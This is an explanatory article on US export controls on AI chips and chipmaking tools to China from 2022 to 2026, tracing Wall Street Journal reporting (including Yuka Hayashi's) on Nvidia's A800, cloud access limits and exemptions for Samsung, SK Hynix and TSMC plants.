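# Yuka Hayashi's Wall Street Journal Reporting on AI Chip Export Controls

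## Yuka Hayashi's career and the October 2022 controls

Yuka Hayashi is a former Wall Street Journal reporter who covered trade and economic security from Washington, including US export controls on advanced chips. Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most capable AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, which data centres use to train and run AI models. The same rules limit China's access to chipmaking machines, which come mainly from US, Dutch and Japanese companies.

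### From Tokyo to Washington

Hayashi is from Tokyo, where she earned an economics degree at Waseda University. She then earned a master's in journalism at Columbia. According to The Asia Group's staff profile, *Yuka Hayashi*, she started out at Reuters and covered economic policy, business and finance for Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, in New York and Tokyo. From 2004 to 2015 she was a Journal correspondent in Tokyo, where she wrote about Japan's economy and society and East Asian geopolitics, and spent a year covering the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident.

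Hayashi then moved to Washington. The Hinrich Foundation's *Yuka Hayashi*, a shorter profile, describes her beat there as economic and trade policy under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The Asia Group's profile mentions only Trump and Biden but adds economic security, which usually includes export controls.

She has since moved into policy work. The Progressive Policy Institute's page *Yuka Hayashi* lists her as a senior fellow at the think tank, working on trade, economic security and US relations with East Asia. She is also a vice president at The Asia Group, a corporate consultancy, where she oversees research across the Washington and Tokyo offices. Her statements in that role are a consultant's views rather than Journal reporting.

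Hayashi had left the Journal by February 2025 at the latest, and probably by the middle of 2024, though none of these profiles gives a date. Two decades at the paper, counted from 2004, would end in about 2024. By June 12 of that year she was publishing with the institute. In *New PPI Report Highlights Economic Realities Behind Japan's Bid*, Hayashi (2024) linked Japanese companies' growing investment in the United States to a shrinking, ageing population at home. The Asia Group's *Media Mentions* lists her as a vice president commenting to Bloomberg on the February 2025 summit between Prime Minister Ishiba and President Trump.

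Several of the best-known changes in chip policy came after Hayashi's time at the Journal. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped AI chip exports to much of the world. According to Caixin Global (2025), the US imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, and Nvidia announced in July that deliveries would resume. A deal giving the US government a share of the revenue followed that summer.

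### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, does not examine every shipment. The exporter first has to work out whether it needs a licence.

To find out whether an export needs a licence, the exporter first looks up the item on BIS's Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a code and a reason for control, such as national security. The exporter then checks that reason against a chart of destination countries. The same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Even if the list and the chart don't require a licence, the exporter still has to consider the customer and the purpose, because an ordinary item can need one if it is going to a particular company or will be used for, say, missile work.

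If a sale needs a licence and no standing exception covers it, the exporter applies to BIS and states what the item is, who will get it and what they will do with it. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can then approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The regulations often set a default decision. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while case-by-case review has no default. A licence requirement is not quite a ban, but under a presumption of denial the practical difference can be small.

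In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Allen and Goldston (2025) sort the government's powers into list-based controls, end-user controls, end-use controls and services controls. The first three follow the steps above, covering what the item is, who receives it and what it is for. Services controls restrict the work people do for a foreign customer, even when no goods cross a border. Allen and Goldston also identify gaps between US powers and those of allied governments. These gaps matter because a US rule achieves less if a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker can lawfully make the sale instead.

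### The Entity List and limits on a kind of chip

The Entity List is an end-user control maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It names foreign organisations to which specified US items may not be sent without a licence. On December 15, 2022, BIS announced 36 additions in a press release, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), and said that the licence requirements would "severely restrict" their access to US goods, software and technology. It cited support for China's military modernisation, human rights violations and the risk of diversion, in which a buyer passes the goods on to someone else. One of the 36 was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips.

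On the same day, BIS removed 25 parties from a separate list, the Unverified List, after officials completed successful checks on them. That list covers companies whose use of US goods BIS has not been able to confirm. The lists therefore also give BIS leverage, because a company that lets inspectors in has a way to get off the Unverified List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal*, amended Part 744 of the export regulations, which covers end users and end uses. Limits on a kind of chip are in the Commerce Control List, a separate part of the same regulations, and work differently.

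If the Entity List were the only control, a Chinese cloud company that is not on it could buy an AI chip. A technical limit on that kind of chip blocks the sale because it applies to every buyer in China, including hospitals and universities. If the chip falls just under the limit, the cloud company can buy it, but a listed company whose entry covers the item still needs a licence.

Listings and technical limits can also be evaded in different ways. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary or middleman that BIS has not yet listed. A technical limit is harder to evade with paperwork, but a chip designer can make a China-specific version of a chip that falls below the limits in force.

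Four days before the October rule, the Journal story *U.S. Seeks to Further Restrict Cutting-Edge Chip Exports to China* (Fitch and McKinnon, 2022) described advanced chips as "underpinning both military systems and data-processing capabilities that drive modern economies." That overlap is the basic difficulty in choosing between the two instruments. A government worried about the Chinese military can list military suppliers, but thousands of civilian companies can buy the same chips and might pass them on. Restricting the chip itself closes that route but also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the military.

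### The rule of October 7, 2022

In 2014 the Chinese government set a goal of building a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. For some years Washington did little to obstruct this goal through export controls. Steinfeld (2025) writes in a law journal article that chip controls on China were virtually nonexistent less than a decade ago. In October 2022 the Biden administration announced restrictions that The China Project's *China to limit the export of two critical metals used in chips* (2023) calls "sweeping".

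BIS announced the new controls on October 7, 2022 as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into effect before addressing public comments. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) summarizes the stated purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips and to manufacture high-end chips. The provisions took effect in stages over two weeks and drew on all four of the powers that Allen and Goldston distinguish.

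BIS added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List. The new entry covered chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and transfers data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the control by lowering only one figure. Its A800 kept the A100's processing power but cut the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second.

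The rule also covered some chips made outside the United States with US technology. Without that extension it would have left a large gap, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced processors. BIS separately expanded the range of foreign-made goods that 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List could not receive without a licence. It also imposed a new end-use control on items bound for supercomputers in China.

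**Chipmaking tools.** A country that cannot buy AI chips can try to make them, so BIS added certain manufacturing equipment to the control list. It also required licences for goods going to any plant in China that makes chips beyond these thresholds:

| Type of chip | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which process data | Non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres, or below |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
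| NAND flash, used for storage | 128 layers or more |

For logic chips and DRAM, a smaller number means a more advanced product. Manufacturers increase NAND storage by stacking layers, so the rule sets a minimum number of layers for those chips. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features in a memory array. The nanometre figures for logic chips are more generation names than measurements, which is one reason the rule also mentions the transistor type. "Non-planar" transistors rise from the surface of the chip instead of lying flat.

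BIS would review applications to supply Chinese-owned plants under a presumption of denial, but would judge applications for plants owned by multinationals case by case. Case-by-case review was worth a great deal of money to South Korean and Taiwanese companies, which had large factories in China. A temporary general licence let companies continue some manufacturing in China for products to be used outside China. BIS also required licences for parts and equipment that would help China build its own chipmaking tools.

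From October 12, US persons needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at certain plants in China. The term covers US companies, as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. An American engineer who serviced machines at an advanced Chinese factory had to stop or wait for a licence, even if every machine there came from Japan. This restriction on people was perhaps the most unusual part of the rule. Tools need constant maintenance and adjustment, and experienced staff hold much of the knowledge required, so a plant that owns the equipment can still struggle to run it well without them.

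BIS gave military reasons for the controls and also cited human rights. It argued that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous systems, and make its military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate. Thea Rozman Kendler, then assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said that China was using supercomputing to "monitor, track, and surveil its citizens" and to "fuel its military modernization."

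The aim may not have been only military. The Congressional Research Service notes that leaders in both countries regard semiconductors and AI as critical to economic competitiveness as well as national security. Fitch and McKinnon discussed the coming restrictions alongside the tax breaks, factory grants and research money, worth nearly $77 billion, that Washington hoped would bring chip manufacturing home. This helps explain why Chinese officials and some US companies saw the rule as economic policy too, though it does not show that the military case was a pretext. China made up about 35% of the world semiconductor market in 2021 by industry estimates, and US chip companies warned that losing sales there would leave them less to spend on research.

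Observers also differ on how far the rule broke with earlier practice. Steinfeld writes that the US has historically controlled as narrow a range of technologies as possible, to avoid putting its own producers at a disadvantage, and that the chip controls generally follow this principle. Within days of the announcement, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, described the strategy as choking off China's access to the future of AI. Both descriptions can be right. The rule covered few products and left China free to keep making the older chips that run cars, appliances and many weapons, but for the products it covered, it applied to the whole country rather than to a list of suspect buyers.

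### Several reporters, one subject

More than one Journal reporter covered chip controls. Asa Fitch and John D. McKinnon wrote the preview of October 3, 2022, and the rule that followed that week confirmed its headline. Roush (2025), in *Here are the WSJ tech journalists whose jobs were eliminated*, reports that Fitch covered semiconductor companies, including Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and that the Journal cut his job in March 2025.

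Reporting on how Chinese buyers got around the controls again came from other reporters. *China's Chip Evasions*, a set of three Journal stories by Raffaele Huang and Tracy Qu (2025), was a finalist in the international reporting category of the Livingston Awards, a prize for young journalists.

*WSJ editor Tucker on DC layoffs* (Roush, 2024) reproduces a memo of February 1, 2024, in which Emma Tucker, the Journal's editor in chief, closed the Washington business team and the Washington-based US-China team and reassigned their subjects to other teams. The memo did not name the reporters who were leaving.

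Because so many people at the Journal covered the subject, another outlet's reference to "the Wall Street Journal" is weak evidence of who wrote a story. For example, The China Project credits the Journal with first reporting, on June 27, 2023, that Washington was considering tougher curbs on AI chips, but it doesn't name a reporter.

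## The case for tighter limits: AI chips and cloud access

The Journal published two stories in the summer of 2023 about gaps in the October 2022 rule. The first, on June 27, covered chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China. The second, on July 4, covered cloud access, which means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. Hayashi may have written the June story with Asa Fitch and John D. McKinnon, and the July story with McKinnon, but the outlets that summarised them credit only the newspaper. The bylines are unconfirmed, so both stories can be credited only to the Journal.

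### The June 27 report

The Commerce Department could act as soon as early July to stop Nvidia and other companies from shipping AI chips to China without a licence, according to the story's opening, as quoted in investingLive's *U.S. Considers New Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* (2023). Nvidia already needed a licence to sell the A100 there. Fox Business' *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China* relayed that the new restrictions would extend this requirement to the A800, the version Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 rule.

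The Journal attributed all this to unnamed "people familiar with the situation", and the Commerce Department and Nvidia declined to comment. *US Eyes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Geopolitical Rivals* (Edwards, 2023) summarized the Journal's stated reason as concern that adversaries could use the chips to develop weapons and hack computer systems. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* described a broader worry in the administration that AI built by private Chinese companies would end up serving Beijing's military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

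The same story also covered a possible limit on leasing cloud services to Chinese AI companies, which officials would probably delay until after Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's visit to China in early July. It also mentioned an executive order restricting US investment in China, which President Biden issued that August.

After the report, Nvidia, which then earned about a fifth of its revenue in China, fell as much as 3.2% in after-hours trading and its rival AMD about 3%, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Leads Sell-Off After Report of More U.S. AI Chip Curbs* (2023). The Chinese hardware suppliers Inspur and Unisplendour each fell 10%. On June 28, Lincoln Daily News' *Chip stocks smacked as U.S. mulls fresh curbs on AI access* put the losses at 4% for Nvidia, 3.3% for AMD and 0.7% for Intel. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned of "a permanent loss of opportunities for the U.S. industry",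 as Axios reported, but said demand for advanced chips was so far ahead of supply that the company's results would not suffer for now.

### What the A800 showed about the 2022 limit

The government controlled the A100 to make it harder for Chinese developers to train advanced AI models. If Nvidia can sell them a chip that calculates just as fast, or a developer can rent the A100 itself in another country, American companies lose some sales and the developer trains the model anyway. Officials who wanted tighter limits for this reason only had to accept the reasoning behind the 2022 rule and ask that it apply to chips with the same use, without showing that every Chinese AI company worked for the military.

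The A800 is the clearest case. Nvidia kept the A100's processing score and lowered only the transfer rate, so the chip no longer met both parts of the 2022 test for export controls.

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score (624 trillion operations per second × 8 bits) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Transfer rate with other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 test: score of at least 4,800 **and** rate of at least 600 GB/s | Licence needed | No licence needed |
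| October 2023 test: score of at least 4,800, at any transfer rate | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Limiting the transfer rate made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Fast links make a chip especially suitable for this, according to Hetzner (2023), *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But a slower link only lengthens the part of the work that depends on it. Suppose a training run on A100s spends 80 hours calculating and 20 hours waiting for data. On A800s, the calculating still takes 80 hours but the waiting rises by half to 30, so the run takes 110 hours instead of 100. Real runs vary, and engineers can often overlap calculation with data transfer, but the modest slowdown in this example helps explain why Chinese companies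 were willing to buy the A800.

Nvidia did the same with its next generation, selling an H800 in place of the H100. Neither sale broke the rule. Officials called the gap a loophole, though one could equally say that Nvidia had met the specification they published.

### The rule of October 17, 2023

No new rule came out in early July, and in mid-July chip executives went to Washington to argue against further limits. Shortly before the rule came out, a US official told Reuters that it would block some AI chips just under the existing limits and make companies report shipments of others (*Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*).

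BIS announced the rule on October 17, and it was to take effect on November 17, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). The rule dropped the transfer rate as a criterion, as the law firm Finnegan notes, so a score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. The A800 and H800 needed a licence.

If BIS had only removed one criterion, designers could have worked around the other, for example by selling several smaller chips that each scored below 4,800. BIS therefore added a second test, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. Companies could sell chips in a "gray zone" below these thresholds only after notifying the government, which could refuse. OODAloop, a news digest, takes this from the Journal's story on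 the rule, *U.S. Tightens Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, and gives no byline for it.

Boak (2023), in *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions*, reports that the rule's limits could now also reach companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the licence requirement by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. On the same day, BIS added 13 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

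Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the package as a signal to chip designers not to bother developing high-performance chips for China. That may have been the intention, but a numerical limit still leaves room for chips below it, and Nvidia later made the H20 to stay under the limit. The notification requirement was perhaps the more important change, since it gave officials a chance to stop a new China-specific chip before it sold in large numbers.

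The June story correctly forecast that the Commerce Department would require licences for the A800, and gave the right reason. It said only that the department "could" act as soon as early July, so it was not wrong about the timing. But the rule came more than three months after that date, 16 weeks after the story, and took effect a month later. This suggests that unnamed officials are more reliable about what a government is drafting than about when it will finish. Markets reacted again, and Nvidia's shares closed 4.7% lower on October 17, according to Hetzner, although the company repeated that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results.

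### The July 4 report on cloud access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy A100 chips could still rent access to them through cloud providers. According to Fortune (2023), the Journal's July 4 story said that Washington was considering making these providers seek permission before serving Chinese companies that train AI models on their services. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest providers, had the most at stake. SiliconANGLE's *US to restrict sale of AI cloud services to Chinese companies* (2023) reported that the Journal's sources, again people familiar with the matter, expected the rule within weeks.

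Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Journal that any Chinese company could get access to an A100 through any cloud provider. "That's totally legal," Weinstein said, in remarks that CSET reproduced. Weinstein said the administration could stop US cloud companies from serving users linked to military, security or intelligence services in China and other countries of concern, a narrower option than banning particular chips from cloud services.

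Restricting cloud access was legally harder than changing a chip threshold. According to a CSET analysis that year, BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, which put it outside the export regulations. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Singapore, the chip stays in Singapore. BIS also treated the customer, rather than the cloud provider, as the exporter. The remaining option was its power to restrict US persons, which it had used to stop American engineers from servicing advanced Chinese factories.

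CSET's analysts advised against using that power to cut off all users in China. A foreign cloud company could take Americans off its China sales team, and no allied government had an equivalent power to stop it. Cloud providers had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they were using, so BIS would have struggled to prove that a provider knew it was serving someone in China. Customers could also rent larger numbers of weaker chips that the rules did not cover.

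The narrower option had firmer legal support, because Congress had strengthened BIS's authority over support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in December 2022. It would also have spared ordinary businesses. But it shares a weakness with the Entity List: it depends on knowing who the customer really is. A military user can get a civilian company to rent the chips, or can use the model that company trains. Officials who thought private Chinese AI would reach the military anyway had little reason to be satisfied with this option.

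*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a paper published in October 2023, offers some evidence that customer checks are practical. It notes that providers already record the type of chip and the hours used, because they need both to send a bill. Orders for thousands of chips usually go through a sales team, so a provider knows about its largest customers before they start. Because of its privacy commitments, a provider generally can't see what customers use the chips for. A rule based on the amount of computing is therefore easier to apply than one based on what the customer is doing.

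### From legal renting to the rule of November 2026

No cloud rule followed within weeks, and the Biden administration never issued one beyond some limited steps in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Under guidance issued with that rule, cloud providers could be aiding a violation if a customer trained a model on their chips and then exported the model without a licence. Providers were supposed to ask about the customer's plans, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before that period ended, that it would not enforce the rule.

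Congress also tried to let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate, and the House later passed a revised version. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting more chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a Journal report of November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The following month Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, also from the Blackwell generation, and both arrangements were legal.

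Tan presents the case for closing the gap as a matter of consistency, since it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use. The article also gives reasons for waiting. American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI from work done on American cloud services. Foreign data centres required to vet every customer might turn to Chinese chips instead. A threat to cut off cloud access is useful in negotiations only until the government carries it out. Tan adds that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one, which is a fair point but applies much less to a customer with 15,000 chips.

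A first binding step came in January 2026 as a condition of looser export rules. BIS began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, exporters had to meet requirements that included customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The requirements did not affect chips already in other countries.

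On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on a related problem, Chinese companies buying chips for their own units abroad. The October 2023 rule had required a licence for those sales. When the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had reworked chip licensing worldwide, exporters could argue that the older requirement had lapsed with it. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had used this opening to get Blackwell chips without licences.

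BIS answered that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had never stopped applying. Companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, needed a licence wherever the chips were going. But the guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had until BIS said otherwise. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that BIS did not define the term.

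The guidance covered chip purchases but not rentals. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive a Blackwell chip but could still rent one from a Malaysian company. In June, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers (CNAS, 2026). The export regulations still did not directly cover cloud access in July, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

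**The data centre rule.** That changed with a new rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls chips according to their end use rather than treating renting as an export, which avoids the old difficulty of applying export controls to services. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

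"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, at one data centre or across several that are linked and work as a unit. An A100 scores 4,992, so about 2,400 of them would reach the threshold. A B200 scores roughly 36,000, based on Nvidia's published performance figures, so about 330 would be enough, and Tencent's 15,000 would total about 45 times the threshold. Small customers can still rent chips, which makes the rule much narrower than a ban on cloud access.

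Data centres already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue the service. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data centre deals contestable. Companies can submit comments until January 19.

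BIS (2026) gave much the same reason for the rule that the Journal's sources had given in 2023, namely that remote computing must not become a way around the limits on shipments. The July 4 story had therefore identified a real policy goal, but the rule came more than three years and a change of president later. It applies to the supply of chips rather than requiring permission for each Chinese customer. It may also leave a Chinese developer that loses its capacity in Malaysia able to rent in Virginia, because BIS described its target as data centres in third countries, and Tan notes that a sale of chips to a company operating inside the United States is not an export.

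## The case for exemptions: allied factories and company lobbying

On June 12, 2023, Hayashi reported in *U.S. to Allow South Korean, Taiwan Chip Makers to Keep Operations in China* that U.S. officials would keep a large exemption from the limits on chipmaking tools, allowing South Korean and Taiwanese companies to keep and expand their existing plants in China. The article ran under Hayashi's byline alone, although outlets that summarised it generally credit only the newspaper. Two weeks later, the Journal reported that Washington might tighten its limits on AI chips.

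### The June 12 report

Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, had shared the news a week earlier with the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's lobbying group. People who heard him speak told the Journal that the exemptions would last for the "foreseeable future", and the Commerce Department declined to add anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. to Let Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC Expand Fabs in China*. The exemptions, granted in October 2022 for one year, covered Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design.

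The Journal's later stories on AI chips and cloud access relied on unnamed people describing unfinished plans. In this case, the responsible official had told the industry directly, though the Journal had the remarks second-hand. The summaries still disagreed about how long the extension would last. The Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Admin Won't Enforce Its Own Ban on Chips Made in China* put it at one more year, while Stratfor, in *Washington Extends Export Control Exemptions to Foreign Fabs in China Indefinitely* (2023), expected no end date and was proved right that October.

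In a passage in Slashdot's *US To Allow South Korean, Taiwan Chip Makers To Keep Operations* (2023), Hayashi presented the decision as a sign of how hard it was to isolate China from high-tech goods in such an integrated industry. Chipmakers had resisted, as had governments in Asia and Europe. South Korea, whose largest export market is China, complained most.

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Journal that the exemptions made the United States look "very weak". PC Gamer's *The US won't force the world's biggest chipmakers to back out* quotes him as saying that a government "can't control technology when two huge firms get to do whatever they want".

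Two Republican senators, Rubio and Hawley (2023), cited the story in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on June 28. They wrote that BIS had presented the exemptions as a one-year grace period for winding down restricted business, and was now making them open-ended. They also argued that Korean and Taiwanese companies would take market share from the American, Dutch and Japanese companies that obeyed the controls, and that Chinese engineers would have more technology to copy. They gave the example of a former Samsung executive whom South Korean prosecutors had charged with stealing blueprints to build a copy of a Samsung factory in China. Such theft is a real danger, but refusing to let Samsung buy American machines for its own Chinese plant would not have prevented it.

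### Why the allied plants mattered

The allied plants in China were right at the thresholds beyond which the October 2022 rule required licences even for ordinary American tools. Samsung and SK Hynix were making 128-layer NAND in China, and TSMC was making 16-nanometre chips in Nanjing. Without an exemption, the companies could have kept their existing machines, but chipmakers have to upgrade often to stay competitive, so a plant that can't buy new tools gradually loses its business.

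The main worry was a shortage of memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix together held 70.9% of the world market for DRAM and 52.9% for NAND, according to KED Global's *US to allow Samsung, SK Hynix to import to China*, and smaller makers such as the American company Micron would have struggled to cover a shortage. Those shares include the companies' plants in South Korea, so they overstate how much the world depended on the Chinese ones. The Chinese plants were still large, though, and Samsung's factory in Xi'an makes about 40% of the company's NAND.

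There was also a strategic argument for exemptions, reported in *How TSMC and other firms making the most advanced semiconductors* (Lim, 2023). Lucy Chen of Isaiah Research, a Taiwanese consultancy, said that if the controls squeezed out the allied plants, their customers would turn to Chinese factories, leaving Washington with "less control and visibility". Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Lim that the controls were meant to limit technology transfer, not to cause trouble for foreign companies in China.

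Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the controls. The exemptions defeated it if the aim was to keep advanced chips from being made in China, but a Samsung plant in Xi'an is a much smaller problem if the aim was to keep Chinese companies from learning to make them, provided that Samsung guards its know-how. The 2022 rule fit the second aim better, since it was stricter with Chinese-owned plants than with foreign-owned ones.

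The permission to expand also had limits. In February 2023, Estevez told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) to expect "a cap on the levels that they can grow to in China". Companies that took factory subsidies under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had to accept ten-year limits on expanding in China, which made the exemption less valuable to any company that also wanted the subsidies.

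### From one-year permission to annual licences

The Biden administration had intended to spare the foreign-owned plants, but the rule of October 7, 2022 did not exempt them. Four days later, officials let at least two non-Chinese chipmakers receive restricted goods without their suppliers seeking licences, according to a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post. Estevez promised to extend these one-year permissions.

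On October 9, 2023, four months after Hayashi's story, Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix indefinite permission under a programme dating from 2007 that lets BIS name a foreign plant as a validated end user. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, among others, vet the plant and decide which items it may receive. Suppliers can then ship those items without a licence for each shipment. The chipmakers' approvals prohibited certain equipment and required reports, according to *US may target Samsung, Hynix, TSMC operations in China, sources say* (Freifeld and Alper, 2025). TSMC got a temporary extension that October and had the same status as the Korean companies by May 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged US Department of Commerce*.

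The status lasted until the end of 2025. That June, the Journal reported that Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, had told the three companies that he wanted to revoke it. The reporters were Liza Lin, Amrith Ramkumar and Raffaele Huang, according to TipRanks, a financial news site. A White House official told Freifeld and Alper that there was "currently no intention" of going ahead, and that the government was preparing in case its trade truce with China fell apart. Ten weeks later, with the truce still in place, the government went ahead with the revocation.

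BIS announced the decision on August 29, 2025, in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It mainly argued that the privilege was unfair because no American-owned plant in China had it. The senators had also argued partly on grounds of fairness. BIS intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not to let them expand capacity or upgrade their technology. This reversed the policy Hayashi had reported, which allowed both.

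The rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), revoked the authorizations of one Samsung company and two SK Hynix companies, including the Dalian plant that SK Hynix had agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. TSMC separately lost the waiver for its Nanjing plant, and Taiwan's economy ministry said this would make the plant's operations less predictable (Fortune, 2025). BIS expected 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would take 495 hours in total, or about half an hour per application, but the wait for approval was the greater burden. Current and former officials told The Wire China, a news magazine, that approvals at the Commerce Department had by then stopped, with tens of thousands of applications pending.

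Washington avoided most of that burden by creating an annual licence, a compromise between the old status and individual licences. It gave one each to Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026 just before the status ended on December 31, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) reported that TSMC received one for Nanjing, which also spared its suppliers from applying individually. An annual licence works much like the old status for suppliers, but it is considerably worse for chipmakers because it limits quantities and they have to renegotiate it every year, even though their factories take years to pay for themselves.

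The ban on upgrades has been less strict in practice than on paper. *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (Kwon, 2026) reports that both Korean companies confirmed to Reuters in October 2026 that they were upgrading NAND production in China in close consultation with Washington. Samsung was moving its Xi'an plant from about 200 layers to 286, and said it was complying with US rules and not adding capacity. A Reuters source said SK Hynix had approval for products of up to 240 layers at Dalian, but Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had cleared.

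SK Hynix had more trouble getting approval to expand. It wanted to fill empty factory space at Dalian and use the revenue to help pay for two NAND plants in New York State, which its American subsidiary Solidigm would build for about $45 billion. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, but Kessler would not agree to more American tools for expansion or upgrades in China, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December, partly because of the licence delays and partly because of a slowdown in the NAND market, according to sources in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

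James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is imposing costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. The Dalian dispute supports this, though the weak market makes it hard to say whether a licence would have saved the project. The Korean companies' share of the memory market was a reason to exempt them in 2022, but it has since become a liability. Lee Min-hyung (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that in December 2026 the US Trade Representative cited nearly the same figures, more than 70% of DRAM and 51% of NAND, in proposing to consider duties of up to 25% on Korean products.

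### Why Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan

South Korea and Taiwan mattered because their companies had plants in China, and the Netherlands and Japan because their companies could sell China the machines that American companies no longer could.

The United States could act alone for a while because American companies dominated several kinds of chipmaking tool, and the October 2022 rule identified 11 advanced types with no foreign substitute. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains why this would not have lasted. Developing a rival tool costs billions of dollars, and Dutch and Japanese companies had seen little point in spending that much to compete with the Americans for a small share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, the same investment could have won them a monopoly there. CSIS estimated that China would probably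 need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The new suppliers could then have challenged American companies in other countries too.

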